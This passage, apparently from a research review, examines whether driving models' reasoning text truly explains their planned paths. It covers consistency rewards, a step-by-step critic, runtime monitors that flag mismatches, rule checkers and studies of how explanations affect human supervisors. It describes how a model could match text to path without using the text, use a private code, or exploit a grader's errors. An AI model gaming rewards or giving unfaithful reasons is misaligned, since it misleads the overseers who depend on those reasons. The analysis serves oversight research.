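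Nguyen and colleagues therefore describe a trade-off between faithfulness and robustness. If the text influences the path, an overseer can learn something about the decision from it, but a mistake in the text can also cause a driving mistake. If the text has no meaningful influence, as in ORION, falsely stating that the road is clear does less harm, but even an accurate statement doesn't explain the decision. They suggest checking the text for invented or missing objects before it reaches the planner, or designing models that limit how far text can affect safety-critical decisions.

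The second suggestion would deliberately give up some faithfulness. A planner could, for example, let its text make the car more cautious but never less cautious. Text that wrongly reported a clear road could then not cancel braking, though a false report of a pedestrian could still stop the car and hold up traffic. Overseers would have to know about this rule, because a statement that the road was clear would no longer explain why the car had set off.

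For the car waiting behind the van, "oncoming lane clear" is the dangerous sentence. The trials did not include a distant cyclist, but one would fill only a small part of the image, so the case may be more like that of the pedestrian at the kerb than that of the stopped car.

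## Can training make the stated reasons more faithful?

Alpamayo 1.5 responds to the meaning of its reasoning text more consistently than Alpamayo-R1. One possible cause is a training stage that rewards the model when its text and path agree. Other researchers have trained a separate critic to check each step of the reasoning, or have taken the reasons from a conventional planner's records, which show what decided the path.

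### Rewarding a match between text and path

NVIDIA first trains its model to imitate examples that pair a reasoning trace with a recorded path. This doesn't force the two to agree, because the model can learn each from the images. In one scene at a stop sign, the trace had the car slow down, stop and then accelerate, but the planned path stopped halfway and never resumed.

In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model generates a group of outputs for the same scene, each with its own trace and path. Output $i$ earns a reward $r_i$, and what matters is how it compares with the group's average $\bar{r}$:

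$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}.$$

Training favours the outputs with the highest $A_i$, while a penalty keeps the model close to its earlier version.

*Alpamayo-R1* describes a reward with three parts. In the first, a large reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1 grades the quality of the reasoning trace from 0 to 5 by comparing it with a reference trace and a camera image. To score consistency between the trace and the path, software converts the path into simple movements such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", extracts the intended manoeuvre from the trace and compares the two using fixed rules. The output earns 1 if both speed and direction match, and 0 if either doesn't or if the trace contains no recognisable decision. The third part rewards paths that are smooth, free of collisions and close to the human driver's.

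The consistency rule checks only the manoeuvre. If the car stays behind the van and the trace describes it as waiting for a cyclist, the output earns the full point even if the cyclist did not affect the decision. Only the reasoning grade assesses the stated cause, by comparing the trace with an explanation of a human's drive.

NVIDIA tested combinations of these rewards on a small version of the model with 0.5 billion parameters.

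| Rewards used | Reasoning grade (0–5) | Consistency (0–1) | Distance from human path (m) | Close encounters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 | 6.9 |
| Reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning and consistency | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 | 6.2 |
| Reasoning, consistency and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 | 3.7 |

The company reports a 45% gain in reasoning quality and a 37% gain in consistency from the first row to the third. No person graded these outputs. The reasoning grade comes from the same kind of critic that supplied the reward, and the consistency score apparently comes from the same rules. The gains therefore show that the model learned to score higher with these graders, but they don't show that an overseer would find its reasons more accurate.

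Training and driving also produce the path differently. During training, the model writes its path as tokens in the same sequence as the text, so one reward can adjust both. On the road, the action expert, a separate network, produces the path, so the agreement between text and path has to carry over to that network.

It may not carry over well. Manalu and colleagues compared Alpamayo 1.5's "left" and "right" traces and found that the accompanying paths ended a median of only 0.01 metres apart sideways. The effect of bends in the road should partly cancel out over 155 scenes, so this result is a little more worrying than the low count of matches, although completed nudges could still explain it.

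Foutter and colleagues had an annotator compare the Alpamayo model's reasoning in 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning. The model's sideways accuracy improved most reliably where the annotator preferred the later reasoning. But better driving evidently doesn't require better reasons, because the model's paths often improved where its reasoning had stayed the same or got worse.

### Training a critic on each step

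A reasoning trace can include a pedestrian who wasn't there and still end in the right manoeuvre. Foutter and colleagues therefore built Pinocchio, a critic that applies their five checks, from the camera image to the path, and used its output as a training reward.

They assembled 40,000 records for it from four equal sources:

- explanations that Gemini had written for recorded drives
- the outputs of their own planner after imitation training
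- records in which they had replaced one part with the same part of another record
- records in which Gemini had rewritten one part to create a subtle contradiction.

In the stopped-car example, the oncoming lane might be empty in the rewritten scene description, while in the justification the car is still waiting for a cyclist. Gemini 3.1 Pro then labelled each pair of parts as consistent or inconsistent, using the camera image, an overhead plot of the car's path and a chart of its speed. Foutter and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to reproduce these labels. On held-out records, its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to both labels, was 87%. It did worst when comparing the scene description with the justification (78%) and best when comparing the justification with the manoeuvre (94%).

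The planner's reward for each output is

$$r = -\text{ADE} + \sum_{e=1}^{5} \log P_e + r_{\text{format}},$$

where ADE is the distance from the human driver's path, $P_e$ is the probability that Pinocchio assigns to "consistent" on check $e$, and $r_{\text{format}}$ penalizes output in the wrong layout. The logarithm makes one bad step expensive. If all five probabilities are 0.9, the sum is about −0.5. If one of them falls to 0.01, the sum drops to about −5.0, which costs the planner as much as straying another 4.5 metres from the human path.

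Foutter and colleagues trained on scenes from the United States and tested on about 20,000 from Germany. They compared the critic with a reward based only on the path and with a judge model that used NVIDIA's grading scale. They used Gemini to determine which traces passed.

| Training | Distance from human path (m) | Passed all five checks (%) | Description matches image (%) | Path matches justification (%) |
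|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.12 | 27.7 | 48.0 | 43.2 |
| Path-only reward | 4.17 | 43.4 | 51.7 | 59.1 |
| Judge model | 4.28 | 57.5 | 76.9 | 64.8 |
| Pinocchio | 4.32 | 61.4 | 69.2 | 71.1 |

About half of the improvement over imitation came from the path-only reward, which did not score the text. This is probably because a planner that brakes and turns more like a person also matches an ordinary description of driving more often. Pinocchio added another 18 points but lost 15 centimetres of accuracy. Its lead over the judge model is much smaller, at 3.9 points in Germany and 2.4 on held-out American scenes, and the judge model described the scene better. Nearly four in ten traces still failed at least one check.

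The small lead is hard to interpret because Gemini wrote the reasoning that the planner first imitated, labelled the critic's training examples and graded the final results. Pinocchio had in effect been trained to predict the final grader's judgments, while the judge model had not. Gemini's labels mostly agreed with those of four people, but that comparison used traces collected before this training. Because the planner was then trained on feedback that imitated Gemini's judgments, it could have learned to exploit Gemini's mistakes, and detecting that would require people to grade the new traces.

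### Hazards painted into the scene

Foutter and colleagues expected faithful reasoning to matter most in rare situations. They had Gemini add a hazard to 66 of the German scenes, such as a fire on the road, a vehicle on the wrong side or a fallen cyclist. Gemini then compared each model's output before and after the edit, and had to identify the hazard itself from the two images. A response counted as a success only if it earned the top mark. For a joint success, the text and path had to fit both the hazard and each other.

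The rate of joint success was 7.6% for the planner trained with Pinocchio and 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5, a ratio that the researchers report as 1.6 to 1. The percentages correspond to these numbers of scenes:

| Model | Text responded | Path responded | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Pinocchio | 12 | 21 | 5 |
| Trained with judge model | 6 | 14 | 3 |
| Path-only reward | 11 | 16 | 3 |
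| Alpamayo 1.5 | 11 | 10 | 3 |

The headline difference is two scenes, which could easily be chance. The difference in path responses, 21 against 10, is less likely to be chance, but it doesn't isolate the critic's effect, because Alpamayo 1.5 has a different design and training. The path-only planner is a fairer comparison, and it responded in 16 scenes.

In one edited scene, which resembles the street with the van, Gemini had added a person in a high-visibility vest beside a stopped delivery truck. The explanations from the path-only planner and the planner trained with Pinocchio both mentioned the person, but only the Pinocchio-trained planner slowed down. Alpamayo 1.5's explanation described nudging left for the truck, and its planned path was erratic.

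The table also includes a less favorable result for the critic. In at least nine scenes, the planner trained with Pinocchio changed its path appropriately even though its text had not both identified the hazard properly and stated a suitable response. Evidently, the image can change this planner's path without the planner first stating a correct reason. An overseer who saw only the text would not have known why the car was braking.

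### Taking the reasons from a planner's records

Both of these methods start from explanations that people or language models wrote after watching a drive. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the records of rule-based planners, whose programs contain the actual steps that led to each path.

They use three such planners in simulation. One keeps a safe gap to the vehicle ahead, and another adds rules for changing lanes. The third generates candidate paths, rejects the unsafe ones, scores the rest and picks the best. For each type of scene, the researchers select the planner that drives it most reliably. Their software records the planner's constraints, candidates and scores without affecting its calculations, then converts them into text with four parts. For the stopped car, an invented example might be:

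| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Scene | Stationary in own lane, route continues straight |
| Constraint | Stopped vehicle 6 m ahead |
| Candidates | Pass on the left: rejected, conflict with cyclist. Stay: safe |
| Decision | Remain stopped |

A vision-language model with 4 billion parameters then learns to write this text from camera images, followed by the planner's path. The training set has about 77,600 examples from 520 scenarios.

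These labels accurately describe how the path came about, unlike the observers' guesses in BDD-X. Gao and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is tied to the motion "by construction".

That holds for the planner, because removing the cyclist from its input would change which candidates it rejects. But the network that imitates the planner doesn't run that program. It is trained on pairs of text and path to predict both. If it can predict the path well enough from the images, it doesn't need to use the text it has just generated. The planner's calculation links the cause to the path, but the network can reproduce both outputs without reproducing that calculation.

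The labels can also contain facts that are missing from the network's input. For example, a lane-change rule that weighs how hard other drivers would have to brake depends on traffic behind the car. In one of the two camera set-ups, the network receives only the front, front left and front right views, so it would have to guess that part of the reason.

Gao and colleagues measure the accuracy of the path. With three cameras, adding the detailed text reduced the average error over three seconds from 0.47 to 0.26 metres, and the share of paths beyond a set error limit from 8.3% to 6.4%. With eight cameras, the average error fell from 0.54 to 0.26 metres. A shorter version of the text, which gave the decision without the full account of rejected candidates, produced most of the improvement.

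These benefits are much larger than those Song and colleagues found when they compared training with and without written reasoning. Perhaps the planner's text helps more because it includes quantities, such as gaps to other vehicles, that everyday-language explanations leave out. As with Alpamayo-R1, the improvement could come from training on the text rather than from using it while driving. Gao and colleagues don't report testing whether the car sets off when "6 m ahead" is changed to "60 m ahead" in the text. They give an example of the text and path agreeing but don't score the agreement.

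All the tests took place in simulation and measured the network against the planner's own path, and the network inherits its teachers' weaknesses. A planner that treats every stopped vehicle ahead as traffic would wait behind the van for hours. Its records would contain the true reason for the wait, and the network would learn both the mistake and the explanation. Gao and colleagues recommend using the method for training and diagnosis, alongside other safety checks.

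### Matching the words without using them

A reward for agreement between the stated reasons and the path depends only on those two outputs, so a model could get the full reward by learning to describe a path it was going to take anyway.

Suppose that in the scene with the van, the model writes "wait" in 60% of its attempts and "pass" in 40%, while the path it plans from the images alone always has the car wait. Text and path then agree 60% of the time. The model can raise this to 100% by making the path follow the text, so that the car pulls out whenever the model has written "pass". It can also reach 100% by always writing "wait", in which case the text has no influence on the path. Both solutions earn the same reward. The reward encourages the planner to use the text only as long as the text varies in ways that the images don't predict.

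Chembu and colleagues believe that current driving models produce language in parallel with the path, although their evidence for Alpamayo 1.5 is thin. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) reports that training on counterfactual reasoning changed which manoeuvres models tended to choose, and that this change persisted after reinforcement learning. Yet masking an object altered the models' decisions about equally often whether or not the object was a cause, while people changed their decisions only when a real cause disappeared.

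NVIDIA argues that penalizing every mismatch between a model's stated reasoning and its actions makes the actions follow the reasoning. The experiments in *Alpamayo-R1* show that the two match but don't test why. Foutter and colleagues concede that a match doesn't prove the reasoning caused the action, but they defend their checks as necessary conditions for faithfulness that are practical to train on, whereas direct interventions generally aren't.

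They did try two rewards aimed at reliance on the text. One compares how probable the model's path $a$ is after its own reasoning $z$ with how probable it is after five substitutes $\tilde{z}_k$ that argue for a different manoeuvre:

$$r_{\text{swap}} = \tanh\left(\alpha\left[p(a \mid o, z) - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} p(a \mid o, \tilde{z}_k)\right]\right).$$

Here $o$ is the camera images and other inputs, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the reward responds. A planner that ignores its text gets zero, because the two probabilities are equal. The other reward uses no substitutes and measures how much the reasoning raises the probability of the path over having none. A model could score well on this reward by using a private code, for example by mentioning a cyclist before every slow path, whether or not one is there.

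On the German scenes, 43.9% of traces passed all five checks with the substitution reward, almost the same as with the path-only reward. With the other method, 25.0% passed. These scores can't show whether either method worked, because the checks measure agreement, not the dependence that both methods were meant to increase.

The direct test would be to train one model with and without such a reward, edit the text in both versions, and compare how far their paths move. Tang and colleagues add two conditions for a fair edit. The new text must still be a plausible trace, and the expected change should be no more specific than the text. Replacing "wait" with "pass" should produce an overtaking manoeuvre, but not a particular set of waypoints. Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 are the closest to such a pair so far, but they differ in more than the reward.

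## Can a mismatch between words and path serve as a warning?

Suppose the car behind the van generates the text "wait for the cyclist" and then plans a trajectory that pulls out. At least one of the two is wrong, whether or not the text influences the planner, and software can detect the conflict before the car moves. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum treat the manoeuvre in the reasoning trace as a specification for the trajectory. A runtime monitor, software that checks a system while it operates, raises an alarm when the trajectory departs from the stated manoeuvre.

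Engineers normally have to write such specifications in advance. Here the driving model writes a new one with every plan, which helps only if the text describes something the car should do.

### How often the text is usable

Yu and colleagues ran Alpamayo 1.5 in a simulator that reconstructs scenes from real drives, and collected 150 traces with their trajectories. Annotators judged each trace without looking at the trajectory. To count as reliable, a trace had to cite causes visible in the scene, propose a safe manoeuvre and connect the two sensibly.

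Fifty of the traces, a third of the total, failed. Of these, 43 had poor grounding, such as a "lead vehicle" that was in the next lane. Seven contained an unsafe proposal and six were incoherent. Some traces had two of these faults.

The text was least reliable for the manoeuvres needed to deal with the van. Of the traces about following a lead vehicle, 40 of 52 passed, compared with 16 of 42 about lane changes and 3 of 10 about accelerating to overtake. One rejected trace proposed nudging left round the vehicle ahead with a car coming the other way. The researchers chose scenes for variety, so these rates don't describe ordinary driving.

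In 26 of the 100 reliable traces, the trajectory did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. One annotator labelled most of the data, and a second checked only ten pairs.

### Three ways to compare a sentence with a path

The simplest monitor converts the text and the trajectory into labels from a fixed list, then checks that the labels match in order. It uses a dictionary of 200 phrases for the text and thresholds on speed, acceleration and curvature for the trajectory. This takes about 2 milliseconds, but the monitor missed 17 of the 26 mismatches and raised 13 false alarms, for an F1 score of 0.38.

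The next monitor uses a judge, usually a language model, to compare the text with waypoints taken every 0.8 seconds along the trajectory. The judge scores their agreement from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm. This method handles varied wording better, but the waypoints give sideways position relative to a straight line along the car's initial heading, so a bend in the road can look like a manoeuvre.

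The lane-aware monitor adds a detailed map. It lists the routes that the car could follow from its current position and picks the one that fits the trajectory best:

$$\text{route} = \arg\min_j \sum_k e_{k,j}^2,$$

where $e_{k,j}$ is the sideways distance of waypoint $k$ from the centre of route $j$. The judge then also receives the car's offset from the centre of that lane at each waypoint.

In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge left because a trash bin was sticking out into the lane. The lane bent to the right, so the trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the right of the initial heading. Relative to the lane's centre, however, the car moved 1.5 metres left, from 0.96 metres on the right to 0.54 metres on the left. When given raw waypoints, the judge flagged a contradiction between the explanation and the trajectory. When given this lane information, the same judge accepted them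 as consistent.

Lane data corrected false alarms on 21 pairs in the benchmark, and in 16 of those the two ways of measuring sideways movement differed by at least a metre. This makes it more likely that bends in the road also caused some of the contradictions in Manalu and colleagues' left-or-right test.

Lane data improved the F1 score with all four judges. Jev 1.14 is a decision model, which returns a probability for each possible score and writes no text.

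| Judge | F1, raw waypoints | F1, with lane data | Median time per check, with lane data (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.58 | 0.71 | 30.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.62 | 0.78 | 3.75 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.61 | 0.82 | – |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.10 |

The small Qwen model with lane data did better than Opus 5.5 without it. Some of the gain may come from the instructions and examples, which the researchers also adapted to the lane data.

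The remaining errors include overly literal readings. One judge rejected "stop" because the car was still moving at a few centimetres per second. Judges also misread "keep distance" because they had no data on the gap to the vehicle ahead. For the same reason, the monitor could not check whether the car would pull out *behind* the cyclist.

Alpamayo 1.5 produces ten plans a second, so a monitor has 100 milliseconds to check each one. Only Jev comes close to that speed, and it is the least accurate of the four with lane data. DeepSeek could check about one plan in 38. A car at 50 km/h would travel more than 400 metres before Qwen finished checking a single plan. Successive plans overlap, so a monitor may not need to check them all, but Yu and colleagues do not establish how many it can skip.

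### What an alarm is worth to an overseer

The annotators also judged whether each of the 100 trajectories would create a hazard if the car drove it. Nine would, and seven of those were inconsistent with their text. Of the inconsistent trajectories, 27% were unsafe, compared with 3% of the consistent ones.

The best monitor, which used Opus 5.5 and lane data, flagged all seven unsafe trajectories. It also flagged 18 of the 91 safe ones, so only 28% of the trajectories it flagged were unsafe. A better judge would hardly improve on that, because the annotators' own labels would have flagged 26 trajectories, including the same seven unsafe ones. Most mismatches are harmless, as when a car announces a lane change and then stays in its lane.

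Unsafe plans should also be much rarer on the road than in this benchmark. If one plan in 1,000 is unsafe and the monitor's rates stay the same, the share of correct alarms is

$$P(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{0.001 \cdot \frac{7}{9}}{0.001 \cdot \frac{7}{9} + 0.999 \cdot \frac{18}{91}} \approx 0.004.$$

In 100,000 plans, the monitor would catch about 78 of the 100 unsafe ones and raise nearly 20,000 false alarms. At ten plans a second, that is about two false alarms every second. Neither a safety driver nor a remote operator who answers requests from many cars could use such a signal. An engineer could reasonably use it to choose which recordings to examine first, because a flagged plan is still about four times as likely to be unsafe as an average one.

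Ordinary driving involves more lane following and fewer difficult manoeuvres than the benchmark, so the false-alarm rate would probably be lower. But these figures cover only the traces that people had already judged reliable, and a car on the road has nobody to filter out the rest. The full set of 150 contained 17 unsafe trajectories, eight of which came with unreliable text.

### Reducing the number of alarms

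One way to reduce false alarms is to require several flags in a row. When Yu and colleagues required two consecutive flags from the Qwen monitor, the share of its alarms that pointed to a real mismatch rose from 58% to 88%, but the share of mismatches it found fell from 88% to 60%. With three consecutive flags, it found only 44%. A stricter threshold has a similar effect. If only a score of 1 raises an alarm, 77 to 88% of alarms are correct, depending on the judge, but the monitor finds only 27 to 42% of mismatches.

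Filtering over time also helped in *LSRE* (2025), which describes a classifier for risky driving situations. Over 30 minutes of normal simulated driving, the filtering cut the share of frames with a false alarm from 8.29% to 0.98%. If the mismatch monitor could reach a false alarm rate of 1% without missing more unsafe plans, about 7% of its alarms would be correct in the example above, but it would still raise a false alarm about every ten seconds.

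How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens after each one. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, worked this out for robot arms that can stop and restart a task. In simplified form, acting on alarms pays off only if the false-alarm rate stays below

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,S}{K},$$

where $p$ is the share of attempts that fail, $d$ the share of failures detected, $S$ the average saving from acting on a detected failure and $K$ the cost of a false alarm. In their tests, even a perfect detector could afford false alarms on only 2.0 to 3.3% of successful attempts.

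That limit is specific to the robots, which gain only a little time by stopping early, whereas preventing a crash is worth far more. With the numbers from the driving example, acting on every alarm would be worthwhile if the benefit of averting an unsafe plan were at least 250 times the harm from a false alarm. Recording the plan for later review easily meets that condition. Sudden braking on a fast road may not, because it can itself cause a crash. Many unsafe plans would also never lead to a crash, since the car replaces them a tenth of a second later.

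### Unsafe paths that match their text

Two of the nine unsafe trajectories matched their text. To find more such cases, Yu and colleagues ran the model in 117 hazardous or unusual scenes, which yielded 15 unsafe trajectories with reliable text. Five of the 15 matched their text. The best monitor from the main test flagged seven of the 15, and lane data gave no clear advantage in this test.

Even a perfect consistency monitor would miss dangerous driving when the car's words match its path. The car could write that it will pass the van once the oncoming lane is clear, do exactly that, and hit the van's open door. It could also overlook the cyclist, write that the lane is clear, and pull out into a collision.

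Training that rewards agreement between text and path could make mismatches less useful as a warning. It reduces mismatches but doesn't necessarily reduce unsafe plans at the same rate, so a monitor that looks for mismatches could miss a larger share of the unsafe plans. A developer who reports fewer alarms would need separate evidence that the driving has become safer.

### Monitors that ignore the text

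According to *Commit2Drive* (2026), guaranteed limits on what a driving model can do come mainly from rule-based software outside the planner, which doesn't need a stated reason. Yu and colleagues compared their monitors with two simple ones of this kind. A detector for unusual camera images found at most three of the nine unsafe trajectories, with 16 false alarms. A monitor that warns when another road user is within the area the car could reach in two seconds found four, with 33 false alarms. The researchers use both as reference points and expect stronger monitors to do better.

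*ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more capable monitor. It predicts how the car and everyone around it will move over the next three seconds, and takes control if the car's plans keep leading to a collision. On simulated routes full of hazards, 64% of its takeovers were necessary and it caught 94% of violations. In a ten-route test, acting only when four of the last five checks found a hazard raised the share of necessary takeovers from 30% to 67%, without missing any violations.

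These figures look much better than 28%, but hazards were common on those routes. UniAD, one of the driving models tested, completed only 14% of them without help. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the frequency of hazards affects the share of correct alarms. The paper's monitor reads a planner's internal outputs. When set to catch half of all collisions, it was correct in 47 to 63% of its alarms on recorded drives, depending on the planner, and in 95% in a simulator where half of the samples led to a collision.

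Xiong and colleagues also let the car brake when the monitor raised an alarm, which cut UniAD's collision rate in that simulator from 63.9% to 23.7%. Yu and colleagues tested their monitors only on recorded pairs, so there is no comparable evidence that acting on a mismatch makes driving safer.

Comparing words with the path can still reveal a misread direction. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) points out that monitors based on distance and speed are not designed to detect this error. If the car writes "turn left" but turns right onto an empty street, nothing is close enough to trigger them.

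### Traffic rules checked over scene graphs

Software can also check traffic rules against a scene graph, the network of road users, lanes and relations described earlier. In *Specifying and Monitoring Safe Driving Properties with Scene Graphs*, Toledo, Woodlief and colleagues (2023) wrote rules in a logic that can express order in time, such as stopping at some point before passing a stop sign. They tested three leading research systems in simulation and found that the systems broke an average of 71% of the rules at least once. Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues (2024) extended the method in *The SGSM framework* to count separate violations and found almost 1,400 in 30 test runs.

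Some rules require the software to keep track of individual vehicles. A car that is briefly too close to a van, changes lanes and is then too close to another car hasn't followed either of them. *Scene Flow Specifications* (2025) handles this by attaching a lasting label $e$ to each vehicle:

$$\neg\big(\text{tooCloseTo}(e) \wedge X\,\text{tooCloseTo}(e)\big).$$

Here $X$ means "at the next moment", so the car breaks the rule only if it is too close to the same vehicle twice in a row. With such labels, the researchers could express 110 of 114 applicable sections of Virginia's driving code, up from 87. One of these sections forbids moving into the opposing lane to overtake unless that lane is clear for a sufficient distance. This rule would catch the car that overlooks the cyclist, as long as the graph includes the cyclist. The alarm would also identify the rule and the road user involved,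 so an operator could check both against the video.

Toledo, Woodlief and colleagues, in *Correcting Autonomous Vehicle Behavior to Ensure Rule Compliance*, go further and let the rules change the car's controls. The results depend heavily on the graph. One driving system's average red-light violations fell from 0.42 to 0.04 with perfect graphs taken from the simulator, but stayed at 0.42 with graphs built from sensor data.

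The rules can also be too crude. One makes the car stop if anything is within 10 metres ahead in its lane, so the car would wait behind a parked van even if the software had classed the van correctly and the oncoming lane was empty. With perfect graphs, the same system got blocked more often than the original, with the average rising from 0 to 0.26, partly because the original would have pushed forward and collided.

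## Do explanations help people supervise the car?

An overseer who reads that the car is waiting for a cyclist still has to decide whether to intervene. Experiments with people rarely measure whether that decision was right. More often they measure whether people liked the explanation, trusted the car more or understood what had happened. Oversight depends more directly on whether people can predict the car's next action and whether they intervene when, and only when, they should.

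People can like an explanation, trust the car more and even understand more, yet supervise the car less well. Suppose the car has mistaken the parked van for queueing traffic. A remote operator may like a clear message about congestion, trust the car more because of it and answer questions about the street correctly, while the car keeps waiting. OCTET's counterfactual images helped people predict a model's outputs, but that model only classified still images.

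Two rates describe how well a person intervenes. Let $H$ be the proportion of situations in which the person steps in when the car needs help, and $F$ the proportion in which they step in when it doesn't. An explanation helps the person tell these situations apart if it increases $H-F$.

In an invented example, an operator sees 100 stops, of which 20 need help. Without any message, they help in 18 of the 20 and needlessly interrupt 24 of the other 80, so $H=0.9$ and $F=0.3$. With a reassuring message, they help in 16 of the 20 and interrupt 16 of the 80, so $H=0.8$ and $F=0.2$. $H-F$ is 0.6 both times. The message has made the operator intervene less often without making them better at judging which cars need help.

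How quickly and how well the driver takes over also matter. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) separates reaction time, the driver's own rating of the takeover and its objective quality.

### What the car is doing, or why

In *Why did my car just do that?*, which later studies still cite, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) put 64 students in a driving simulator for about half an hour. The students drove, but the car braked by itself when debris or a jaywalker appeared. About a second before it braked, a quarter of the students heard "Car is braking", a quarter heard "Obstacle ahead", a quarter heard both in one sentence, and the rest heard nothing.

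Students who heard only what the car was doing ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 for those who also heard the reason. Hearing only the reason made no difference compared with hearing nothing. Koo and colleagues suggest that hearing "Car is braking" made drivers passive, as though the car had taken responsibility for everything, including the steering.

This is weak evidence for a rule about messages. The researchers tested six measures of driving, including collisions and missed stop signs, and only this one showed an effect. Its $p$-value is about 0.01, and if the six measures were independent, at least one would reach that level by chance about 6% of the time. The students also never had to correct the car, because it was designed to brake correctly. The result therefore concerns how well they steered, while a safety driver's main task is to notice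 when the automation is wrong.

The students felt best about the reason alone and worst about the combined message, even though they drove most safely with it. A company that chose its messages by asking drivers which they liked would have rejected the combined one.

The combined message is also long. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" takes 2.8 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels 39 metres in that time. "Obstacle ahead" takes 0.8 seconds, during which the car travels 11 metres. With only a second's notice, the combined message would still have been playing when the brakes came on.

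### Timing and detail

Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness*, review earlier work on when to give explanations. They report that Haspiel and colleagues found drivers preferred an explanation just before an action to one after it. In a more recent road test by Kim and colleagues, people wanted explanations in risky situations but not a continuous commentary. These findings concern preferences, but supervisors also need an explanation before the car acts, since one that arrives after a manoeuvre comes too late to help them prevent it.

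It is harder to settle how much detail to give, because precise messages expose mistakes that vague ones hide. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) tested this at Oxford with 39 people in a virtual-reality simulator, reported in *A transparency paradox?* Each person took three automated rides of roughly four minutes. On one ride the spoken explanations were vague, calling a red light a "traffic sign" and a cyclist a "vehicle". On the other two they were specific, and the researchers inserted errors, such as calling a pedestrian a cyclist. The car drove correctly on all three rides.

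The ratings run from 1 to 7.

| Explanations | Wrong explanations | Felt safe | Felt anxious | Felt like taking over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | None noticeable | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Specific | 1 of 22 | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Specific | 12 of 24 | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

One error in 22 did not measurably reduce people's sense of safety, but 12 in 24 made them significantly more anxious than either of the other rides did. The urge to take over differed reliably only between the vague ride and the ride with many errors. Participants could not actually take over, so it is unknown who would have done so.

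Omeiza and colleagues treat this anxiety as a drawback for passengers, and it probably is one when the errors are harmless. But if a car confuses pedestrians with cyclists half the time, the safety driver responsible for it ought to be anxious, and a vague message would hide the errors from them. An operator looking at the stopped car needs to read "queueing van", even if the mistake embarrasses the company, because "vehicle ahead" fits both the right classification and the wrong one.

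### Wrong explanations of correct driving

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say?*, separated errors in the explanation from errors in the driving. Online, 232 people with an average age of about 24 watched videos of simulated drives, each 10 to 30 seconds long. They saw each of their scenes three times, with the same driving but a different explanation. In one scene, the car slowed with the accurate message "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road". The second version wrongly gave a cyclist as the reason for braking, and the third got both the action and the reason wrong by describing the car as merging right for a cyclist.

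| Rating | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Comfort in relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control (%) | 36.5 | 24.3 | 16.0 |

All the differences between columns are statistically significant. Confidence in the driving fell by almost half from the first column to the last, even though the driving was the same. It fell further when acting on the wrong description would have led to a crash.

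The drop in confidence seems reasonable, though Kaufman and colleagues regard it as surprising. An explanation that mentions a cyclist when the person can plainly see a pedestrian is evidence of a fault in the car's perception, or at least in how its perception is put into words. Whether the lower rating is justified depends on the design. In a modular system that takes its messages from the planner's object list, a wrong word suggests that the next decision may also be wrong. If a separate explainer writes the text, the planner may have classified the pedestrian correctly.

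Watching the same scene three times also made the errors unusually easy to notice. Participants said they would prefer to take control when asked about an imagined drive, which may not predict whether they would brake in a real one.

At a given level of perceived harm, people were more willing to rely on the car in scenes that were harder to drive. That may be sensible if the car handles difficult manoeuvres better than they do, but it also means they would pay less attention where a planner's output is most likely to be uncertain.

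### Answering people's questions

A car could also explain its decisions only when someone asks. Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025), in *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, showed 83 people six videos of crashes and near-crashes. The cars in the videos had human drivers, but participants were told to imagine an automated car. Afterwards, participants got a written account of the event, a chatbot they could question about it, both, or neither. Everyone then took a quiz on what had happened.

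The median score was 56.7 without any explanation, 58.3 with the chatbot alone, and 65.1 with the written account, whether or not the chatbot was added. The chatbot gave no significant benefit, either alone or in addition to the account. In an earlier round with 17 people, participants often struggled to ask comprehensive questions, which may be why the chatbot alone helped so little. A remote operator who joins a call without having seen the approach would have the same difficulty.

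The gain from the written account is less impressive than it looks, because Molaei and colleagues took the account and the correct quiz answers from the same expert notes. Readers had in effect seen some of the answers. The experts also knew what had really happened, whereas a driving model's account may be inaccurate. Rated workload did not differ significantly between the groups, but participants answered questions at a desk after the event and did not have to watch a car at the same time.

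### Failures without a warning

The experiment closest to a safety driver's real task gave people no stated reasons for the car's decisions. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) studied silent failures, in which the automation overlooks a hazard or plans a path through it without issuing a takeover request. Each of 48 experienced drivers faced six such failures in a motion simulator in Guangzhou. In one, a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked vehicle.

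A quarter of the drivers saw an ordinary view through the windscreen. For the others, a head-up display added boxes round detected objects, the car's planned path in green, or both. During a failure, the hazard had no box or the path ran straight into it, so an attentive driver could spot the problem on the display.

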